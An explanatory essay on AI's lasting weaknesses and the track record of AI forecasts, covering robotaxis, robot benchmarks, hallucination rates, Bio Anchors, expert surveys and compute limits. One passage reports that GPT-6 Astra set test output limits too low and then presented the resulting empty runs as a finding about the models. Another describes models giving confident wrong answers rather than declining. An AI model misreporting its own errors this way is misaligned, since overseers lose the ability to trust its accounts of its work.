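Marcus warned in 2018 that driverless cars might disappoint, and for several years they did. Ford had said in 2016 that in 2021 it would supply ride services with cars that had no steering wheels, but it closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019, but stopped funding the business in December 2024. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

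Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Uber arranged about 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide in late 2025, roughly 700 times as many.

One reason for the delay is that fatal crashes are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate equals the human one, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is about e^(−1.09*n*/100 million). This falls to 5% when *n* reaches 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

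Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Unusual events still cause trouble. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog formed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Levy and Murnane thought in 2004 that computers could not drive in traffic. Computers can now do this, but driving anywhere a person can drive remains a weakness.

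### Robot hands

Results from autumn 2026 give some support to Frey and Osborne's 2023 view that this kind of work was relatively safe from automation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had each model control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models practised each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code they wrote, and were then tested on ten new scenes per task.

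The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

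Google DeepMind trains models specifically for robots. Parada announced the latest one in November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The success rates below come from a Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
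| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These are large gains, but a household would not keep a robot that fails in three of every five attempts to fold trousers. The model also sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with 96% success. If a robot handled 1,000 parts in a shift with the same success rate, someone would have to deal with about 40 failures. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line.

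General-purpose models have become useful for controlling robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. On a simulated test that autumn, four leading general models followed instructions and judged positions better than programs built for robots, but a specialized program beat all four at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, one model recognized a cooking pot but could not lift it properly until the testers told it to hold the handles.

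The speed of recent change casts doubt on whether this weakness will last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robots, found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, so a forecaster would have had a year of evidence that the weakness was stable. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on those tasks rose 21-fold. Playground suspects that AI companies had begun training their models specifically for robots, but its data cannot confirm this.

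A robot can become more likely to beat a rival and still be unreliable. On one set of real robots, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each success. Playground calculates that it would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The nine-in-ten forecast extends a three-month record over twelve months. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, four-fifths of the expected squared error in such a forecast comes from misestimating the slope of the trend.

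### Confident wrong answers

Language models sometimes invent an answer instead of saying that they do not know. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. It calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer rather than declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines about 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines the other 38 or 39. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, since a model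 that declined every question would get the best possible score, 0%.

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way developers score answers encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with even a 10% chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, where *p* is the chance of being right, so *p* must exceed 75%.

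A model can't recall a fact that was missing from its training data, but it can decline to answer. The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that much of this weakness depends on developers' choices and that they could reduce it without a new discovery.

After using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". His experience is compatible with the test results, because the test concentrates on questions that models fail, while Mollick gave one model creative and professional work.

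### High scores and unfinished work

Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

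*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round, in October. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Across Epoch's tasks, models generally did better on clearly defined ones than on ones that needed judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

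Epoch's test is small and covers one organization's work. A score of 65% also does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items it missed may be the hard ones. But benchmarks have faults too. Epoch reviewed eight of them in October and verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

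### Limits and ways round them

None of these weaknesses follows from a known limit on what machines can do. Real limits rule out less than many people think, and a system can often do the useful part of a job within them.

The computing time needed to solve some problems grows exponentially. Suppose that the only way to find the best set of projects is to check every combination. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more projects in the same time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time any program needs to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Chess programs beat people anyway, because winning does not require perfect play. Programs have also found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest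 possible, which is close enough for practical use.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day and a half, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately adds about five days of useful forecast, the time it takes errors to double 3.3 times. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks, because errors in the smallest details grow fastest. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast was somewhat better than the leading conventional system on most measures and used far less computing, producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute, but it did not remove the limit. Forecasters work around the limit by predicting something else, such as the chance of a wet month instead of which days will be wet.

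No system, however intelligent, can extract information that is missing from what it is given. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, and uses the key once, the coded text reveals nothing about the contents except their length. Marcus's networks had a milder version of this problem, because their training examples fitted both "copy the number" and "always end in 0". One odd number in the training data would have ruled out the second rule.

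Physical processes also take time. Nobody can directly observe how a drug affects survival after five years in less than five years. Researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour, and accept the risk that it will mislead them. A forecaster who finds a limit therefore has to check whether the job really needs the impossible version of the task. (Theorems about particular network designs are weaker still, because developers can change the design.)

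### What the lasting weaknesses share

The cases above have features that make both brute force and discovery less effective. With adversarial examples, attackers look for new faults even after a developer has fixed every known one, so a good test result can quickly go out of date.

Driverless cars have to handle rare but important events, and developers collect little data about each one. Robots also need physical trials. A Go program can play thousands of games against itself in an hour, but a robot that takes 30 minutes to do a task can try it only 48 times a day.

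There is no quick way to check research planning or graphic design, so Epoch had to grade the work by hand. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, by contrast, the program determines whether the player has won. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Looking for features that lasting weaknesses share also creates a selection problem, because we can overlook the same features in weaknesses that disappeared. For example, a Go player faces an opponent who adapts, and AlphaGo Zero used this to its advantage by learning from games against itself. Biologists often needed months or years of laboratory work to find the shape of a single protein, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in a standard test very accurately. It had learned from about 170,000 structures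 that biologists had already collected.

These features are good reasons to expect a weakness to last longer, but those reasons can weaken. 智东西 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon now builds simulated copies of real scenes, and a robot can practise a task thousands of times in these copies. If this practice carries over reliably to real objects, costly trials will hold robots back much less.

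## How long-range AI forecasts have fared

Long-range AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field expected machines to match people within a generation, which was much too early. In recent years, forecasters have mostly named dates that were too late, especially for mathematics.

### Early forecasts that came too soon

The best-known early forecast is probably Herbert Simon's 1960 claim, usually quoted from a 1965 book, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early forecasts, read them in context and thinks people exaggerate this one. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage over machines in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. But that caveat was about which jobs would be profitable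 to automate. His forecast about ability failed, because no machine of 1980 or 1985 could do most of the work that people did.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Thirty years later a computer could beat the world chess champion but could not hold a sensible conversation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. That forecast shouldn't count against him, though people still cite it, because he wrote a long denial when the article appeared and later said the quotation was made up. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

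The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design ever better machines around 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Some of this optimism came from chess. Early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that they could then apply the same principles to everything else. They expected AI's weaknesses to disappear together, but chess programs improved only at chess.

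Other researchers were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach the intelligence of a human adult within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. John McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take five to 500 years, and that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He was waiting for discoveries and didn't claim to know when they would come. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had failed.

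A more recent forecast failed for a different reason. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would overcome one weakness, in reading scans, and assumed that this would make radiologists unnecessary. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would do better than they did. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Software can now match radiologists at finding certain problems on certain scans, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, combine the results with a patient's history and advise other doctors.

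### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts knew more about the date than non-experts.

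They also tested a popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected it. More likely, forecasters prefer twenty years because it makes the research sound worthwhile but is too far away for anyone to check during their careers. Forecasters also get almost no feedback, which people usually need in order to improve.

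The predictions were not a random sample. Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection of this kind came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Repeatedly forecasting that human-level AI is twenty years away can be reasonable. Suppose it depended on a discovery that had a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. Human-level AI would then have an even chance of arriving within twenty years, and the odds would be the same in 1980 as in 1960 if nobody had made the discovery by then. But honest forecasters who agreed about that yearly chance would also agree about the date, whereas experts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection often differed by fifty years.

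### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has run large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about what would be possible, not what companies would adopt. Each researcher gives three probabilities, each paired with a year, such as a 10% chance by 2030. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

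*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the next two surveys.

| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
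| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns should be similar, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but they differ by 69 years or more in every survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think of more obstacles. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

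A smaller change of wording also made a large difference. In 2023, researchers asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The published date averages the two groups. Adamczewski points out that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves also takes judgment (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

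In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If these forecasts were based on expertise, we would expect seniority and citations to matter more than where a researcher went to university.

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yet their dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average. The researchers apparently had not set their HLMI dates by estimating how long machines would take to learn each thing they still couldn't do.

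### Milestones early and late

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the narrower forecasts in 2023. By his count, the 2016 researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and were seldom far off. The 2022 researchers did much worse, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they expected and none later. They predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

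Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard problem. Someone who said "six years" in 2016 would say it again in 2022, and whether they looked wise would depend on when the milestone was reached. His figures partly support this. If people had repeated the same number of years, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, but the typical milestone's date moved only three.

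The good result for 2016 is also less certain than it looks. Alexander gives the researchers' date for a high-school history essay as 2023, which was exactly right. But Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings of the question and reported 2026, three years too late. The table uses the combined dates.

| Milestone | Date expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
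| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not yet. Google's newest robot model fails to fold trousers in three attempts out of five |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard university maths contest | 2050 | 2025 |

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached the last of these in November 2025, scoring 118 out of 120 on a Putnam exam on which the best student had scored 90.

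The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI won at the Putnam, but the Putnam win came first. Across the 2022 forecasts, Alexander found almost no relation between the tasks that researchers expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did master (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2). In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked people to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over, and the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics. The question was about whole jobs, so later results in mathematics do not refute those answers. Still, the respondents worked in that field themselves and may have seen its difficulties more clearly than the difficulties of other people's work.

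Even if a forecaster has an accurate list of AI's weaknesses, an expert's sense of which is hardest to fix may not help much in predicting which will last longest.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The question's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In 2023, researchers had expected this in about 2050. The expected date moved slightly later even though OpenAI released its first reasoning model in the meantime, but so small a change could be chance.

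In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, came in November. The researchers' median forecast, which looked 30 years ahead, was 28 years too late.

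Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has consulted regularly since mid-2025, were closer. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less. The event happened before 2040, which is consistent with the median estimate. But 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year if every year is equally likely, and the event came within about a year. On the same assumption, a median of 2054 implied about 2% a year.

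One surprise cannot prove that a low probability was unreasonable, because events with a 6% chance do happen. Better evidence is that AI solved hundreds of problems and that so few people expected anything like it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such results in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

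Todd attributes his mistake to expecting a gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, which models were learning to do, and having new insights, which they had not shown they could do. The gap closed within about a year.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to show why some forecasts are so hard. They distinguished "grind", steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from "insight", which they cannot. Mathematicians seldom predicted when anyone would prove the hypothesis, and Armstrong and Sotala thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. That was sensible, and right for fourteen years. The change came from outside mathematics. Reasoning training and a great deal of computing power turned some of what had needed human insight into grind.

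### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast usually called Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation for AI to match people, and assumed that AI would do so once they could. It therefore avoided the known-weakness assumption.

Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra estimated how many operations training a human-level AI would take by making several comparisons with biology and taking a weighted average. Most of the comparisons started from the computation a human brain does. The highest estimate, 10⁴⁵ operations, counted the computation done by all animal brains during evolution.

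She then estimated the growth of *effective compute*, the computation used to train a model multiplied by how much more efficiently current methods use it than those of a base year. It grows when companies spend more, computing gets cheaper, or there is *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Her median date for human-level AI was in the 2050s.

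By 2026 it was possible to check the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten describes John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. They had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for companies letting training runs last longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at a factor of 1.3 a year and Epoch AI put at 3.0. Over six years, that difference alone compounds to a factor of about 150.

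Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-classification programs, in which the computation needed had halved every 16 months, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered this to 1.3 because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, which nobody could do with human-level AI, and because human-level AI might need progress on several separate problems at once. Both reasons were plausible, but the adjustment moved her estimate further from the actual rate. It accounts for about three-tenths of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from applying a rate for image classifiers to the largest language models.

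The forecast wait for human-level AI depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) GPT-3's effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6), so the wait is 12/0.556, or about 22 years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold | Starting from 2020 |
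|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only spending, prices and training time corrected | 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The calculation simplifies a model in which growth rates change over time. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive, which is one reason her median was later than 2042. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, he got 2030.

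All of these dates are forecasts. AI that matches people at everything had not arrived by late 2026, so people who call the 2050s too late are comparing one forecast with newer ones. The figure of 3.0 is also uncertain. If the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the rate could fall once training runs stop growing.

### Two objections to Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the comparisons with biology and expected someone to find a new kind of method that no adjustment for efficiency could capture. He argued that human-level AI would therefore arrive before the 2050s, either through existing methods or through a better one that the many people looking would find first.

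Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change of method had happened by 2026 and that progress had followed the scaling trends fairly smoothly. It also judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. Whether the method changed depends on whether reasoning models count as a new one. Yudkowsky's reasoning is useful either way. If a weakness can be removed in two independent ways, a forecaster who considers only one of them will, on average, predict too late a date.

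The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the conclusion of Cotra's elaborate model mostly followed from one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for almost any method, however inefficient. So far this objection has mattered little, because so much of the progress has come from higher spending and better algorithms. But Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, and that estimate turned out to be where the model failed.

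Cotra let readers change her inputs and see the effect. But Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. This made the forecast too confident, with less than a 10% chance given to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Recent forecasts and their results

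Forecasters have recently begun to make more precise predictions about AI, and some can already be checked. Epoch AI scored forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most were readers of an AI newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They forecast benchmark results well but badly underestimated revenue.

Todd scored forecasts from the following 18 months, including those he made for LEAP. He concluded that the general public and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what these leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

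| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | 40% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2025 | 41% |
| The same | 62% on Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| The same | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| The same | $16 billion combined yearly revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 | $30 billion |
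| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, another programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% a year early |
| LEAP's superforecasters | $90 billion combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

Todd forecast a lower FrontierMath score than Epoch AI's respondents did, even though his forecast was for a date a year later than theirs. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to its older pace. He often guessed halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

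The same thing happened with METR task length, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that models would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In January 2026, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, forecast that METR's time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 by December. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She also warned that METR was running out of long tasks. Given the wide uncertainty, these figures are a rough guide to how fast models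 are improving.

One well-known forecast was too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman during 2027. They later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates fell after it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. For example, the scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

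At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, and its final events would move to mid-2029. That is a small error compared with those in the surveys, though less time has passed in which to test the scenario. In November 2026 the same group estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research more than it does at that date in the scenario.

### Eighteen months of results and a forecast for 2050

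Despite these results, most experts do not think human-level AI is close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts from that spring for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

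Multiplying those chances by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s, an approximation because it combines the medians of two questions. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was earlier, 2047, even though HLMI also includes physical work and should therefore take longer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

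Recent results can correct the starting point of a long forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace from then on. Suppose somebody forecast in mid-2025 that an ability would arrive in mid-2050, and that by the end of 2026 progress was three years ahead of schedule. AI would have made four and a half years' worth of the expected progress in a year and a half, leaving 20.5 years' worth to go. Those eighteen months of data would fit both a one-time burst and a lasting speedup. The ability would arrive in 2047 if the old pace returned, but in 2033 if progress stayed three times as fast as expected.

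Scores in mathematics and programming rose together, largely because developers had learned to train reasoning models, so the many underestimates from this period are not separate pieces of evidence. The forecasting questions also favoured things that can be measured every few months, so they provide little evidence about weaknesses that have no trend yet or work that is difficult to score.

In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so short-range accuracy did not favor either long-range view. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do the rest of human work.

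In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates. It probably does, but the methods are not fully independent, since everyone involved saw the same new AI models appear. The reviewers also say that too few long-range forecasts have reached their dates to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

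Researchers have misjudged fast progress before. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled visiting MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and finding the field in "explosive growth", with general intelligence apparently not far off. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems had begun to look harder, because powerful new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

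## What could speed up or stop progress over ten years and more

AI developers have used several times more computation each year, and they cannot keep doing so for another twenty years. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7 times a year, through better algorithms and growth of about 3.6 times a year in computation itself. Over twenty years, 3.6 times a year compounds to a factor of about 130 billion. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, it will rise about 840-fold over that period, and spending would have to rise 160-million-fold to make up the difference. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $160 quadrillion, more than a thousand times annual world economic output.

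### Money

On those assumptions the cost of the largest training run grows about 2.6 times a year, so a $1 billion run would become a $1 trillion run in a little over seven years. (Longer training runs have supplied some of the past growth, but developers cannot keep lengthening them either.)

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $410 billion or so on capital projects in 2025. They planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's figures from October. If their annual spending kept growing at that pace, it would exceed the world's economic output in about nine years.

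Companies increasingly borrow to fund AI. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Investors will probably keep paying as long as they expect AI revenue to catch up with spending, so nobody can give a firm date when money will run short. But even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect fast progress, think growth in training computation will slow.

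### Electricity, chips and data

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical input would allow in 2030, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

| Input | Central estimate, in operations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training run grows 3.6-fold each year, it would reach the central estimate of the limit set by electricity in early 2030, and that of the limit set by chips a little over a year later. Both estimates have wide ranges, but growth is so fast that an electricity limit ten times higher or lower would move the date by less than two years.

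Electricity runs short first because power plants and transmission lines take years to plan and build. Epoch AI thought developers might spread a training run over several sites drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts in total. New York City uses about 6 gigawatts on average. Chip supply depends on a few specialized steps, such as making fast memory and packaging it with processors, and a new factory also takes years to build.

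Text could run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. A single training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations would use all of it if developers balanced model size and text as Hoffmann's team recommended. On the same trend, training runs reach that size in 2028. The table's figure for data is higher because it also counts images, audio and video.

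Developers can work around a shortage of training text where a program can check answers, because a model can then learn from its own attempts. The shortage therefore matters most for work that is hard to score, where many of today's weaknesses are.

### If computing power slows after five years

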